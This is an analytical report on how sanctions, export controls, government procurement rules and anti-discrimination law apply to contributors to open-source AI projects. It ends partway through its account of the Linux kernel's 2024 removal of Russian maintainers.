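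The simplest case is the contributor licence agreement, which is a contract about copyright. Americans may not make contracts with SDNs, so a project that requires such an agreement can't accept an SDN's developers. The foundation tells these projects to check signatories against the SDN list.

This reasoning is less secure when applied to employees of a sanctioned company, because sanctions on the company do not put each of them on the SDN list. Helping an engineer with the company's work plausibly provides a service to the company, but helping with the engineer's weekend hobby does not obviously do so. The foundation is wary of developers who claim to be acting "individually" because a sanctioned employer could easily tell its staff to say so. This precaution is sensible, but it will prevent some people from taking part in their own time.

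### One engineer, two patches

Baikal Electronics, a Russian processor designer whose engineer helped maintain parts of the Linux kernel, is on the SDN list. Suppose an engineer at a listed chip company finds that an AI framework crashes on very long inputs, whatever chip it runs on, and sends a fix from a company email address.

The fix is finished and helps every user, so a maintainer who follows the foundation's advice can read it and merge it. If the fix had a small mistake, the maintainer would ordinarily point it out and ask for a test, but here the maintainer has to correct the code and write the test without asking the engineer anything. A reviewer who can't ask why a line is there has to guess, so the project could end up with a worse review of code from the contributors it has most reason to check.

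Whether a project can accept a patch could depend on the paperwork it requires. vLLM asks contributors only to certify that they have the right to submit their code, whereas PyTorch adopted a licence agreement, so the same patch might be acceptable to vLLM and forbidden to PyTorch. The difference may not be that sharp, because an open-source licence also grants permission to use someone's copyright, and OFAC counts copyrights as property. The foundation doesn't explain why accepting code under such a licence is safe when signing an agreement is not. Presumably the permission comes with the exempt code, while the agreement is a separate contract.

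A month later the engineer sends a driver that lets the framework run on the company's own chip. The foundation advises refusing it, even if the code is excellent and nobody discusses it. The exemption doesn't depend on who profits from the information, so the objection must be to what happens after the code arrives. Once the driver is in the framework, maintainers have to test it, repair it when other code changes and ship it in each release, which makes the chip more useful to buyers. The order that blocks the company forbids providing services for its benefit, and this maintenance work looks like such a service.

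If the engineer instead posts the driver on a personal website, customers can add it to the framework themselves and the maintainers have done nothing for the company. The case is harder if an independent hobbyist buys the chip, writes a driver without payment and submits it. The hobbyist has no tie to the company, but the company benefits just as much. The foundation's example involves payment, so it doesn't settle whether the maintainers may accept the hobbyist's driver.

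### Where the exemption comes from

The Linux Foundation's *Key Points for Developers* acknowledges that OFAC has never published clear guidance on how sanctions apply to open-source work. The foundation's advice is a cautious interpretation rather than a ruling, and the foundation tells readers to consult a lawyer. Whether the advice is too cautious depends largely on the history of the exemption.

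Congress created the exemption in 1988 through the Berman Amendment, named after its author, Representative Howard Berman. It denies the president the power to restrict, directly or indirectly, trade in information "regardless of format or medium of transmission". OFAC's short 2022 regulations on Russia don't list informational materials as exempt, but an agency can't use a power that Congress withheld from the president. OFAC confirmed in its 2024 answers that the exemption generally applies. A commentary in *OFAC Russia FAQ 503* notes that OFAC also applied the same amendment's travel exemption to its cyber sanctions, where the regulations were similarly incomplete.

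Counter-terrorism sanctions also rest on a law about American obligations to the United Nations, and that law has no such exemption, according to the commentary on OFAC's *Exempt transactions* (2019). If OFAC lists a company under that programme, a project may not be able to rely on the exemption even to accept an unsolicited patch from it.

OFAC has long interpreted the exemption narrowly. Its standard wording, in regulations reproduced by FindLaw, excludes materials "not fully created and in existence" at the time of the transaction, substantive changes to materials, and help in creating them. The Linux Foundation's distinction between receiving a patch and working on it together comes from this wording. The text of the amendment does not contain these limits, and PEN America's *First Amendment problems remain in wake of latest OFAC pronouncement* objects that nothing in the statute supports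 them.

The limits caused a dispute over scientific journals in 2003. OFAC told the IEEE, an engineers' association that published nearly 100 journals, that editing papers by authors in Iran might be a prohibited service. Berman complained to OFAC that its ruling covered even reordering sentences and correcting grammar, and argued that the exemption should protect editing and peer review. He called the restrictions "patently absurd", according to Physics Today's *US government backs off from imposing restrictions on publishers*. OFAC reversed its position in April 2004, according to IEEE Spectrum's *U.S. Treasury Department Issues Free Press Ruling* (2004).

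In the letter announcing the change, OFAC (2004) concluded that the IEEE's peer review needed no licence, because the reviewers didn't rewrite the paper and the author chose whether to follow their advice. The reviewers could tell an author to gather more data, correct equations, modify the analysis or cut whole sections, and they might then review the revised paper. Copy-editing was exempt as well. But OFAC would consider a service prohibited if Americans and an author in a sanctioned country worked together in a way that led to "co-authorship or the equivalent thereof".

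### Does the IEEE letter support a looser reading?

Much of code review resembles what OFAC allowed. For example, a reviewer points out that a loop reads past the end of a list, and the contributor decides what to do about it. The letter's conclusion also covers any author "with whom transactions are otherwise prohibited", not only those in sanctioned countries. On this reasoning, the maintainer in the chip example could tell the engineer about the mistake and wait for a corrected patch.

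OFAC's letter and the Linux Foundation's advice take opposite positions on who should repair a flawed submission. The foundation would have the maintainer rewrite the patch and say nothing. OFAC allowed the reviewers to comment, but relied on the fact that they did not do the rewriting. The two positions may be compatible, because a maintainer who edits a patch after it arrives is working on the project's copy and not necessarily helping its author. Still, OFAC's reasoning gives little support for treating an ordinary review comment as riskier than rewriting the patch.

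The letter is a limited guide because it was a reply to one publisher's description of its own methods, and PEN America warned at the time that it gave no assurance to publishers who worked differently. IEEE reviewers usually sent anonymous comments through an editor, whereas code reviewers talk directly to the contributor and, on GitHub, can write replacement lines for the contributor to accept with a click. After several rounds, the result could reasonably be called co-authored.

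OFAC dealt with joint writing through a licence, which permits something the rules otherwise forbid. Mondaq's *The Information Divide* describes a general licence of December 2004 that allowed Americans to do various publishing activities with people in Cuba, Sudan and Iran. Five months later, in *Case No. IA-6489* (2005), OFAC accepted that the licence covered IEEE working groups whose members drafted technical standards together. Drafting a standard is much closer to writing software than peer review is, so the decision shows that OFAC can tolerate technical collaboration. But the licence applied only to those three countries, and the decision also suggests that OFAC thought the exemption alone did not cover such work.

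It is also uncertain whether software counts as informational material in every respect. One sanctions programme's definition, in *OFAC 31 CFR 536.306*, excludes software that is "not publicly available", which implies that public code can qualify. But a Justice Department rule on transfers of sensitive data, in eCFR's *Information or informational materials*, limits the same phrase to "expressive material" and excludes anything technical or functional. That rule doesn't govern OFAC's programmes, but if OFAC adopted its definition, it would be doubtful whether source code qualified. The case for AI model weights would be even weaker, since nobody reads them for what they express.

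The most direct evidence of OFAC's attitude to open-source code is its treatment of Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from and runs on open-source software. OFAC sanctioned the service in August 2022. After developers protested, it explained that Americans could still copy, publish, discuss and teach the code, as long as they did not carry out a prohibited transaction. A federal appeals court ruled in November 2024 that the service's unchangeable programs were not property that OFAC could block, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. The episode supports the view that published code is information, but it is less helpful on reviewing a patch from an employee of an SDN, because the court was considering programs that nobody could own or alter.

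On balance, the 2004 letter makes it reasonable to tell an SDN's engineer that a finished patch has a fault. Designing a feature with that engineer would be much harder to defend. A volunteer without a lawyer might still prefer the foundation's stricter advice because the possible penalty is large.

### Guidance and penalties in 2025 and 2026

OFAC's recent activity hasn't made the position much clearer. The March 2026 guidance on sham transactions is about disguised ownership. Jenner & Block also describe three penalties from 2025, all for managing or raising money connected to sanctioned Russians. The largest, about $216 million, was against GVA Capital, a San Francisco venture capital firm. There seems to be no public case of OFAC penalising anyone for reviewing or merging an open-source patch.

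The financial cases are still relevant to foundations because lawyers had advised in each one that the sanctions rules did not apply, but OFAC penalised the client for dealings in which the client knew, or should have known, who was really involved. A maintainer who knows that an anonymous patch came from an SDN's engineer therefore can't rely on the missing company name for protection.

OFAC could settle most of the uncertainty by issuing a general licence for open-source work. OFAC's *Russian Harmful Foreign Activities Sanctions*, with entries up to May 2026, lists licences including ones for journalism, internet communications and certain dealings in patents and copyrights, but none with a title that mentions open source or publishing.

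### European and British sanctions

A project with contributors around the world may also have to follow other governments' rules. The European Union and Britain keep their own sanctions lists and forbid people to make money or "economic resources" available to anyone on them. Economic resources can be intangible, so the ban may cover software, and neither system has a general exemption for informational materials like the American one. But the term refers to assets that someone could use to obtain money, goods or services. A review comment fits that description less easily than it fits OFAC's much broader definition of property.

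The ownership tests can also give different results. In the robotics example, EU guidance would add the two stakes together, as OFAC does, if both owners were on the EU's list. British guidance normally adds separate owners' stakes only if the owners act together or one controls the other's shares, so a British maintainer might be free to work with an engineer whom an American colleague has to avoid. The EU and Britain can also be stricter than OFAC, because they consider control as well as ownership. A listed person who owns 20 percent of a company and appoints most of its board could bring it under EU and British sanctions without triggering OFAC's 50 percent rule.

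The EU and Britain also restrict IT services to Russia. The EU bans IT consultancy for the Russian government and for organisations established in Russia, but not for private individuals. Britain's ban includes individuals who live or are located there. EU law protects people who had no reasonable cause to suspect that they were breaking an asset freeze, whereas since 2022 Britain has been able to fine people for breaching financial sanctions without proving that they knew they were breaking the rules.

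### When obeying one government breaks another's law

Some governments prohibit people from obeying foreign sanctions. The EU's 1996 blocking statute forbids European companies and residents to comply with certain American sanctions on Cuba and Iran unless the European Commission gives permission. A German company that refused to review an Iranian's patch because of the American rules could therefore break European law, even if those rules required its American partner to refuse.

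China's rules may matter more to AI projects because so many contributors live there. Article 12 of the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 forbids organisations and individuals to carry out or help carry out foreign measures that discriminate against Chinese citizens and organisations. Those harmed can sue in Chinese courts. Separate rules from the same year let the Ministry of Commerce order people in China not to comply with a particular foreign law.

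An American software company could face legal risk in the United States and China if its Beijing subsidiary employs a framework's maintainer and a Chinese chipmaker on OFAC's SDN list submits a driver to that framework. If the maintainer helps improve the driver, the American parent could face a penalty for supporting the work. If the subsidiary tells the maintainer to ignore the driver because of American sanctions, the chipmaker could sue the subsidiary in China. It is unclear whether a Chinese court would treat an unanswered pull request as a discriminatory measure, but a company with staff and customers in both countries can't dismiss the possibility.

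The reason for a refusal matters under laws like these. If the project has a published policy of rejecting drivers that lack test hardware or a long-term maintainer, it can turn down a poorly supported driver without applying anyone's sanctions. It can't rely on that policy if it accepts drivers with equally poor support from other companies, or if the driver is well supported.

### Does any of this amount to a nationality rule?

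OFAC's sanctions on Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs) and the companies they own require a project to have a rule based on the sanctions list. Its programmes for Iran and Crimea require a rule based on location, as does the ban on IT services to Russia where it applies. None of these measures restricts people because they are Russian, Iranian or Chinese citizens. For example, an Iranian engineer who has settled in Toronto and works for an ordinary Canadian company can discuss a patch with an American.

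The American rules on Cuba come closest to an exception because they formally cover Cuban nationals wherever they are. OFAC has lifted most of the restrictions for Cubans who have taken up permanent residence in another country, so in practice the rules mainly affect people who live in Cuba.

The American government could go further. The statute behind most programmes lets the president restrict dealings in property in which a foreign country "or a national thereof" has any interest, and there is no general nationality rule only because presidents have not used the power that way. For now, a project that bars every Russian citizen goes beyond what OFAC requires and would need some other justification.

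## What do export controls, government buyers and discrimination law add?

Under American export controls, the laws that restrict sending sensitive technology abroad, citizenship matters only when someone shares technology that isn't public. Most open-source work is public from the start, so these laws usually don't justify excluding people from a project by citizenship.

### Why export controls don't cover published code

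The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover most commercial goods, software and technical knowledge. Exporters may need a licence, depending on what they are sending, where it is going and who will receive it.

The regulations don't apply to unclassified software or technology that has been published, which means made available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". According to the Linux Foundation's *The EAR and Open Source Software*, this excludes published source code, specifications, hardware designs and compiled programs from the rules. A US developer can therefore release a new version of an AI framework without finding out who will download it. EU export law similarly excludes software "in the public domain", which here means freely available rather than out of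 copyright.

The American exclusion owes a lot to a dispute in the 1990s, when the government treated strong encryption software as a munition. In 1995 Philip Zimmermann had MIT Press print the source code of his encryption program, PGP, as a book, because the Constitution protects books. Federal courts later recognised encryption source code as protected speech, and from 2000 the Commerce Department let people publish it without a licence, according to *Open and controlled* (2026), an overview by the French open-source consultancy inno3.

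One reporting formality remains from that period. The Apache Software Foundation told projects that published encryption code to send the code's web address to BIS and the National Security Agency. Since the regulations changed in 2021, only projects that use non-standard cryptography have had to do this. AI tools mostly rely on standard encryption libraries, so few have anything to report.

### Why Huawei's engineers can still contribute

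BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence to receive items covered by the EAR. In May 2019 it added Huawei and 68 affiliates. The Linux Foundation (2019) responded that the listing applied only to transactions subject to the EAR, and that the EAR does not cover published open-source software. The Apache Software Foundation took the same view.

The Entity List restricts what people send to Huawei, so it also helps that a patch from a Huawei engineer goes the other way. The reviewer's reply does go to Huawei, but posting it on a public pull request publishes it. These rules are much looser than those for Specially Designated Nationals, and they let llama.cpp accept and publicly discuss code for Huawei's chips.

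Using a chip is legally riskier than publishing code for it. In May 2025 BIS warned that using certain Huawei Ascend chips could break the export rules, because their manufacturers had probably used American technology without the necessary licence. A maintainer can rely on the publication exclusion when merging a driver for one of these chips, but not when borrowing a chip to test the driver.

### Private code and deemed exports

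The exclusion covers only what is public. As inno3 points out, private branches and restricted repositories remain subject to the EAR even if the rest of the project is open.

Sharing unpublished code can count as an export even if nothing leaves the United States. Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is a "deemed export" to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. If an American company shows a private repository of controlled code to a Chinese engineer in San Jose on a temporary work visa, that counts as exporting the code to China. The rule doesn't apply to US permanent residents, refugees or people with asylum. An engineer who was born in China and later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian.

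This rule does depend on nationality, but its effect is limited because the company needs a licence only if it would need one to send the same code to China. Most ordinary commercial software doesn't require one. The Entity List is stricter, since a listing like Huawei's covers practically everything subject to the EAR.

The table applies these rules to an American project, leaving sanctions aside.

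| What the project shares | With a Huawei engineer in Shenzhen | With a Chinese citizen on a work visa at an ordinary Californian company |
|---|---|---|
| Code in a public repository | No licence needed | No licence needed |
| Comments on a public pull request | No licence needed | No licence needed |
| Code in a private repository | Licence probably needed | Only if the code would need a licence for China |
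| Details of a security flaw before the fix is public | Licence probably needed | Only if the details would need a licence for China |

Security flaws are the most awkward case for a project that otherwise works in the open. When someone reports a serious flaw, maintainers usually keep the details and the draft fix unpublished for days or weeks, so that attackers can't exploit the flaw before the fix is ready. If a trusted maintainer works for Huawei, an American colleague who sends them the draft during this embargo may be exporting technology to a listed company.

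A project's intention to publish a secret patch soon doesn't clearly make the patch count as published under the EAR. The regulations treat some unpublished work as published if its author submits it with that intention, but the provision concerns journals, research and conferences. A cautious project could exclude employees of listed organisations from embargoed discussions and treat them like everyone else once the embargo ends. That restriction would depend on the employer, so a Chinese citizen at an unlisted company could still take part.

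Private chat channels and video calls raise the same problem if people discuss unpublished technical details in them. The EAR don't cover meetings about non-technical subjects such as budgets, events or marketing.

### American controls on model weights

The publication exclusion generally covers open-weight models too, because a developer that posts weights for anyone to download and pass on has published them. Coverage is less certain if the developer approves each download or forbids redistribution, since the exclusion depends on unrestricted circulation.

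In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences to export the weights of certain advanced closed models and explicitly excluded published weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it, effective 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

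The November rule is mainly about chips. It requires licences for advanced chips bound for data centres that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under US arms embargoes. A project that runs a Chinese company's patch on a few test machines is unlikely to provide anywhere near that much computing power.

Even without a general rule on weights, BIS can require a particular company to get a licence. On 12 June 2026, it required Anthropic to get one before giving any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, access to two of its closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees (Chen 2026, *Anthropic is complying with a government order*). Anthropic couldn't verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide, according to *How Export Controls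 Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

For 18 days, the government applied a nationality rule to an AI product, and Anthropic, a large company with paying customers, could obey it only by shutting everyone out. A volunteer project knows far less about its contributors than Anthropic knows about its customers, so it would find such an order even harder to obey.

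An order of this kind would do little about weights that are already public. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models if governments apply them at the right points, but that developers lose control of the weights once they publish them. The government also seems to be treating American open-weight models more leniently. According to Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, they are exempt from its voluntary safety review of new frontier models.

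If Congress or BIS required a license to publish model weights, someone would probably challenge the requirement on free-speech grounds, as people did with encryption code. The outcome is hard to predict. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech and recommends building constitutional safeguards into any licensing system either way.

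### China's draft controls

Chinese export law could also restrict the same contributors. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of those that are banned from export or need an export licence. Twenty-three are AI technologies, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The consultation closed on 15 November, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

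A large model would need a licence if it took at least 10^26 operations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten. 荣 (2026) finds in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article for a Chinese news magazine, that Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 all exceed the parameter limit. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has fewer parameters, at 1.6 trillion, but ranks in the top ten. A model trained on what China classes as "important" data would need a licence whatever its size, and exporting one trained on "core" data would be illegal.

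The draft makes allowances for open source. In 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the commerce ministry says the controls exclude technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. New open-source releases would still count as exports, but the ministry promises them automatic licences, so exporters would need to do little more than file a form. DeepSeek's published weights therefore stay outside the controls, though the company might have to file a form for its next model.

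The new list would improve on existing Chinese law by including an equivalent of the American exclusion for published software. Before the draft appeared, inno3 had warned that neither China's 2020 export control law nor its 2024 regulations on dual-use items had one. The law and regulations themselves would still lack it.

Until the final list takes effect, exporters have to register transfers of the listed technologies, and they judge for themselves whether a transfer counts. One trigger is licensing technology from China for use abroad, which could include releasing it under an open-source licence. 玉渊谭天's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a commentary from an account affiliated with the state broadcaster, reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, have registered and then completed open-source releases. That suggests the system works for large companies with lawyers, but it is less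 reassuring for an engineer who contributes at weekends.

Most patches to AI tooling, such as crash fixes, would be unaffected because they don't transfer a listed technology. A patch that reveals a new method of linking chips in a large computing cluster might transfer one, since the draft covers such methods. The engineer's employer would then need to apply before the engineer opened the pull request. A company worried about making a mistake might require staff to clear every contribution first.

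Security research would face tighter limits. The draft restricts exports of AI methods for finding software flaws and bans exports of AI systems that generate and alter malicious code. An automatic licence doesn't cover banned technology, so a Chinese researcher who built such a system to test defences might be unable to release it.

The ministry says it looks at whether restricted technology moves from China to another country, so the controls depend mainly on location. They could affect an American engineer in Shanghai, but they normally wouldn't cover a Chinese citizen who develops something in Toronto for a Canadian company.

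The ministry has reason to keep this system light because open releases have helped Chinese models spread abroad, but it could still tighten it. AsiaOne cites a Reuters report from July that officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models.

### What American government buyers ask

A government can also influence projects through what it buys. Its purchasing rules bind its agencies and suppliers, not volunteers, but suppliers may in turn pressure the projects they rely on.

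In July 2025 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued a memo on foreign influence in the department's technology, after reports that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain the Pentagon's cloud systems. Under the memo, the department won't buy software "susceptible to adversarial foreign influence". A broad reading could rule out any software that accepts public pull requests, including Linux, and the Pentagon could hardly operate under that rule. A narrower reading would cover software that someone under a hostile government's control can change without effective review.

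Defence buyers already ask whether a supplier is under "foreign ownership, control or influence", meaning that a foreign state could steer it. This works for companies, which have owners and directors to investigate, but works poorly for a project like vLLM, whose code comes from employees of many competing firms and from volunteers. The buyer is more likely to question the contractor that builds vLLM into a product. That contractor could maintain its own reviewed copy of the code, which would satisfy the buyer without removing anyone from the project.

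Congress has been more specific about AI models. Section 1532 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 bars the Pentagon from using or acquiring AI systems from DeepSeek or High-Flyer, the Chinese investment firm behind it. The ban extends to systems from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The defence secretary can waive the ban case by case, for example for research or counter-terrorism. Section 6604 requires guidelines for removing DeepSeek from the intelligence agencies' systems.

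Section 1532 applies to AI systems based on where they come from. It would keep the Pentagon from running a DeepSeek model, but it doesn't obviously apply to an American-hosted serving tool just because some of its contributors live in China. Other sections of the act address such tools indirectly. Section 1512 requires a security policy for the Pentagon's AI that covers risks such as data poisoning, and section 6601 directs the National Security Agency to identify weaknesses in the AI supply chain. These measures require checks on systems and suppliers, but the research service's summary mentions no requirement to check individual contributors.

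On 17 December 2025, Senator Tom Cotton wrote to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, asking that the government be able to monitor foreign influence on open-source software and "track contributions from developers in adversary nations" (Cotton, 2025). He cited the XZ backdoor, the Pentagon's use of a package whose only maintainer is a developer based in Russia, and the presence of Huawei and Alibaba among the 20 largest corporate contributors to open source.

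The request is more modest than a ban, and it concerns where developers are, so it would leave out a Russian citizen in Berlin. Cotton's examples support it unevenly. Tracking could help an agency notice that it depends on one person in Russia, but it would have helped less with XZ, where the attacker's location is still unknown. The figures for Huawei and Alibaba show how much they contribute, which is a reason to understand the dependence but isn't evidence of sabotage.

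Cairncross does not appear to have replied publicly. The cyber subcommittee's May 2026 summary, in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, lists sections on reporting AI incidents and approving AI models faster, but none on foreign contributors to open-source software. Congress could still add one before the bill becomes law.

### A company that bars its Chinese employees

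Suppose a Californian company with 200 employees leads a public AI project and hopes to sell to the Pentagon. To reassure buyers, it bars every employee who is a Chinese citizen from working on the repository. One of them is on a temporary work visa and another is a permanent resident. An employee who was born in Wuhan but is now an American citizen keeps access.

None of the rules described so far requires this. The code is public, so giving an employee access to it is not a deemed export. Section 1532 concerns AI systems, not whom contractors employ. The Pentagon memo might make the company nervous, but it refers to foreign influence only in general terms and doesn't require excluding staff by citizenship.

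The employees' best claim is probably under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers with at least 15 employees to discriminate by national origin. Title VII doesn't mention citizenship, and in *Espinoza v. Farah* (1973) the Supreme Court allowed a company to refuse to hire all non-citizens. But the court also said that Title VII protects non-citizens from national-origin discrimination. A company that excludes Chinese citizens while admitting Canadian and Indian ones is in a much weaker position than one that treats all foreigners alike.

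The company might argue that its rule isn't based on origin, because the colleague from Wuhan still has access. That is a reasonable defence, but a court could still find that citizenship was a pretext for discrimination by origin. The company also couldn't easily dismiss the harm as trivial. Since *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), employees who challenge a transfer need to show only some harm to the terms of their job, and losing the public work on which engineers build their reputations could qualify. Title VII's national security exception covers only jobs that are subject to security requirements under a statute or executive order.

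A separate immigration law forbids discrimination by citizenship status, but it covers hiring and firing rather than assignments. It protects American citizens, many permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum, but not most people on temporary visas. If the company dismissed the permanent resident because there was no other work to do, that employee might have a claim. The law allows discrimination that a statute, regulation or government contract requires, so the company would have a much stronger defense if it could point to a specific clause in a Pentagon contract than if it only wanted to look safe.

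Export controls don't excuse a rule broader than they require. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle the Justice Department's claim that its export-compliance checks discriminated against permanent residents, partly by demanding their foreign passports.

The answer changes if the company also has a private branch containing controlled technology. Showing that technology to the visa holder could be a deemed export to China, so the company could keep that employee out of the branch until BIS granted a licence, while leaving the public repository open to everyone. It would have no export-control reason to exclude the permanent resident from either the branch or the repository.

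In Europe, the result would depend on the country. The EU's race equality directive of 2000 prohibits discrimination based on racial or ethnic origin but doesn't cover different treatment based on nationality. A Chinese employee in the company's Berlin office would therefore have to show that the rule was really about ethnic origin, or that it put people of Chinese origin at a disadvantage the company couldn't justify. An employee in London would have a simpler case, because Britain's Equality Act 2010 defines race to include nationality. Employers there usually can't justify direct discrimination on business grounds, although the act has exceptions for matters such as national security.

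### Volunteers and their personal data

Volunteers have weaker protection because Title VII covers employees, and American courts often begin by asking whether the person received pay or other substantial benefits. Someone who sends an occasional patch from Shanghai has almost no chance of qualifying as an employee.

A volunteer in the United States might have a stronger claim under a civil rights law of 1866, now known as Section 1981, which protects the right to make contracts regardless of race. Courts have extended it to discrimination by ancestry, and some also apply it to private companies that discriminate against non-citizens. A contributor licence agreement is a contract, so a Chinese citizen may have a stronger claim against a project that refuses to sign one with them than against a project that never asks for one. California's Unruh Act also forbids businesses to discriminate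 by citizenship in the services they offer, but no court appears to have decided whether access to a public repository is such a service.

Even asking about citizenship can cause legal trouble in Europe. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to organisations based in the EU and to some others that offer services to people there. An organisation that collects nationality or location data needs a lawful basis and may collect only what it needs for a stated purpose. A legal obligation counts as a lawful basis only if it comes from EU or member-state law, so an obligation under American law alone is not enough. The organisation would probably have to show instead that its legitimate interest outweighed the contributor's. The rules are stricter for data that reveals ethnic origin, which nationality sometimes does.

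inno3 recommends adding a declaration of origin and residence to contributor agreements or to the Developer Certificate of Origin, along with a promise to report any personal status that might trigger sanctions or export controls. Contributors would make the statement themselves, and maintainers wouldn't have to verify it. This would be cheap, but an attacker could simply lie. Adding it to the sign-off line would also put the answers in the project's public history, where anyone could use them to compile a list of contributors by country. Contributors in the EU can ask an organisation to erase their data in some circumstances, but a project can't recall the thousands of copies of its history that other people have already downloaded.

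## How have the Linux kernel and other projects excluded Russian contributors?

In October 2024, the Linux kernel removed eleven developers, ten of them with .ru email addresses, from its list of maintainers and reviewers. The kernel's leaders later explained that the problem was the developers' employers. American sanctions don't require a project to exclude people for being Russian. Two smaller projects, OpenTofu and QEMU, have also applied sanctions to Russians, in quite different ways.

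### The refusal of Baikal's patches

Kernel maintainers had turned away a Russian company's work 19 months earlier. In March 2023, Serge Semin, an engineer at the processor designer Baikal Electronics, sent 13 fixes for Linux's networking code from his company address. Other developers had started reviewing them when Jakub Kicinski, a networking maintainer, replied that the maintainers did not "feel comfortable accepting patches from or relating to hardware produced by your organization". He asked Semin to stop sending networking contributions until further notice.

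Baikal is on OFAC's SDN list, but not all the fixes were for its own chips. One was for a component from the Taiwanese company Realtek, and another was for a Chinese processor. Under the Linux Foundation's 2025 guidance, a project could merge finished fixes like these and refuse only those that helped Baikal's hardware. Kicinski refused them all, but he told Semin directly and publicly that Semin's employer was the reason.

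Konstantin Ryabitsev, who holds a senior position at the Linux Foundation, defended the refusal in a personal post. He argued that Baikal sells almost exclusively to the Russian state, and that other companies pay for the years of review, testing and repair that kernel code receives. This is a good reason to refuse a driver for Baikal's hardware, but a weaker reason to refuse a fix for Realtek's.

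At about the same time, the code-hosting company GitHub blocked the account of Alexander Amelkin, the developer of the server-management program ipmitool, according to Slashdot's *Russian Developers Blocked From Contributing To FOSS Tools*, which summarises a report in The Register.

### The October 2024 patch

The kernel's MAINTAINERS file lists the parts of the kernel and who maintains each one. On 18 October 2024, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux Foundation employee, posted a patch that deleted some of its entries. Kroah-Hartman (2024) attributed the change to "various compliance requirements" and added that the entries could return "if sufficient documentation is provided". Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and has the final say over its code, merged the patch two days later along with unrelated changes.

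Kroah-Hartman removed eleven people, though news reports said about a dozen. The count can be checked against a patch by Kexy Biscuit (2024) that tried to restore all 178 deleted lines. Kroah-Hartman had changed 26 entries, deleting 21 entirely and removing one name from each of the other five. Nine of the eleven were maintainers, and the other two, Sergey Shtylyov and Vladimir Georgiev, were reviewers.

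Developers are supposed to send a patch to the maintainers of the code it changes and copy in the reviewers. Being listed in the file doesn't by itself let anyone merge code into Torvalds's version of the kernel. The eleven therefore lost their formal standing and stopped receiving proposed changes automatically, but they didn't lose the kind of access that Jia Tan gained over XZ Utils. Removing them would have done little to stop sabotage, had that been the aim.

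The removed Russian maintainers could still submit code, according to a developer quoted in The Insider's *11 Russians removed from Linux kernel software development project*. The drivers they had written also stayed in the kernel at first, Tom's Hardware reported in *Linus Torvalds slams supporters of delisted Russian driver maintainers as 'trolls'*.

### How the reason came out

Geert Uytterhoeven, a longtime kernel developer, replied on 21 October that the explanation was "very vague" and asked Kroah-Hartman to spell out the rules. WangYuli (2024), a developer at the Chinese software company UnionTech, asked for the removed maintainers to be notified. According to The Insider, Kroah-Hartman replied to WangYuli privately that the change affected only maintainers and that WangYuli should contact the company's lawyers.

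On 23 October Kexy Biscuit proposed reversing the patch and asked who would be removed next. Nine developers endorsed the proposal, including Nikita Travkin, whom Kroah-Hartman had removed, and several who worked on Chinese versions of Linux.

Torvalds refused the same day. He blamed the protests on "Russian trolls", pointed to the sanctions on Russia, and wrote that the requirements were "not just a US thing". He also asked whether people expected him, as a Finn, to support Russian aggression. That question made a legal precaution sound like a political judgement on the people removed, and it left out the more relevant fact that Torvalds has been an American citizen since 2010, so OFAC's rules bind him personally. In a reply to the news site Phoronix, which TechnoCat quotes in an online discussion, he said he was under no non-disclosure agreement but would not repeat what the lawyers had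 told maintainers.

A day later, James Bottomley, another senior kernel developer, posted the lawyers' advice with permission. It applies to people whose company is on OFAC's SDN list, is subject to an OFAC sanctions programme, or is owned or controlled by a listed company. The project can collaborate with these people only within limits, and they "cannot be in the MAINTAINERS file". To return, a removed maintainer had to give the Linux Foundation's lawyers documents showing that they did not work for an SDN. Bottomley agreed that "we should have been more transparent".

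This rule is list-based and doesn't mention citizenship. It is a little broader than OFAC's test, which counts ownership but not control. It also requires people to prove a negative. That is easy for someone with a contract from another employer, but it is unclear which document would satisfy the lawyers if a volunteer had no employer.

### Did the eleven work for sanctioned companies?

kirr (2024), in *It was EVERYONE who have .ru in their domain to be removed*, searched the MAINTAINERS file for .ru addresses before and after the patch. There were ten people with such addresses before it and none afterwards. The only other person removed was Semin, who used a Gmail address.

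The table compares the addresses with what is publicly known about each person's employer.

| Person | Address in the file | Public evidence of a tie to an SDN |
|---|---|---|
| Serge Semin | Gmail | Sent patches from Baikal, an SDN, in 2023 |
| Dmitry Rokosov | SberDevices | The company is a subsidiary of Sberbank, an SDN since 2022 |
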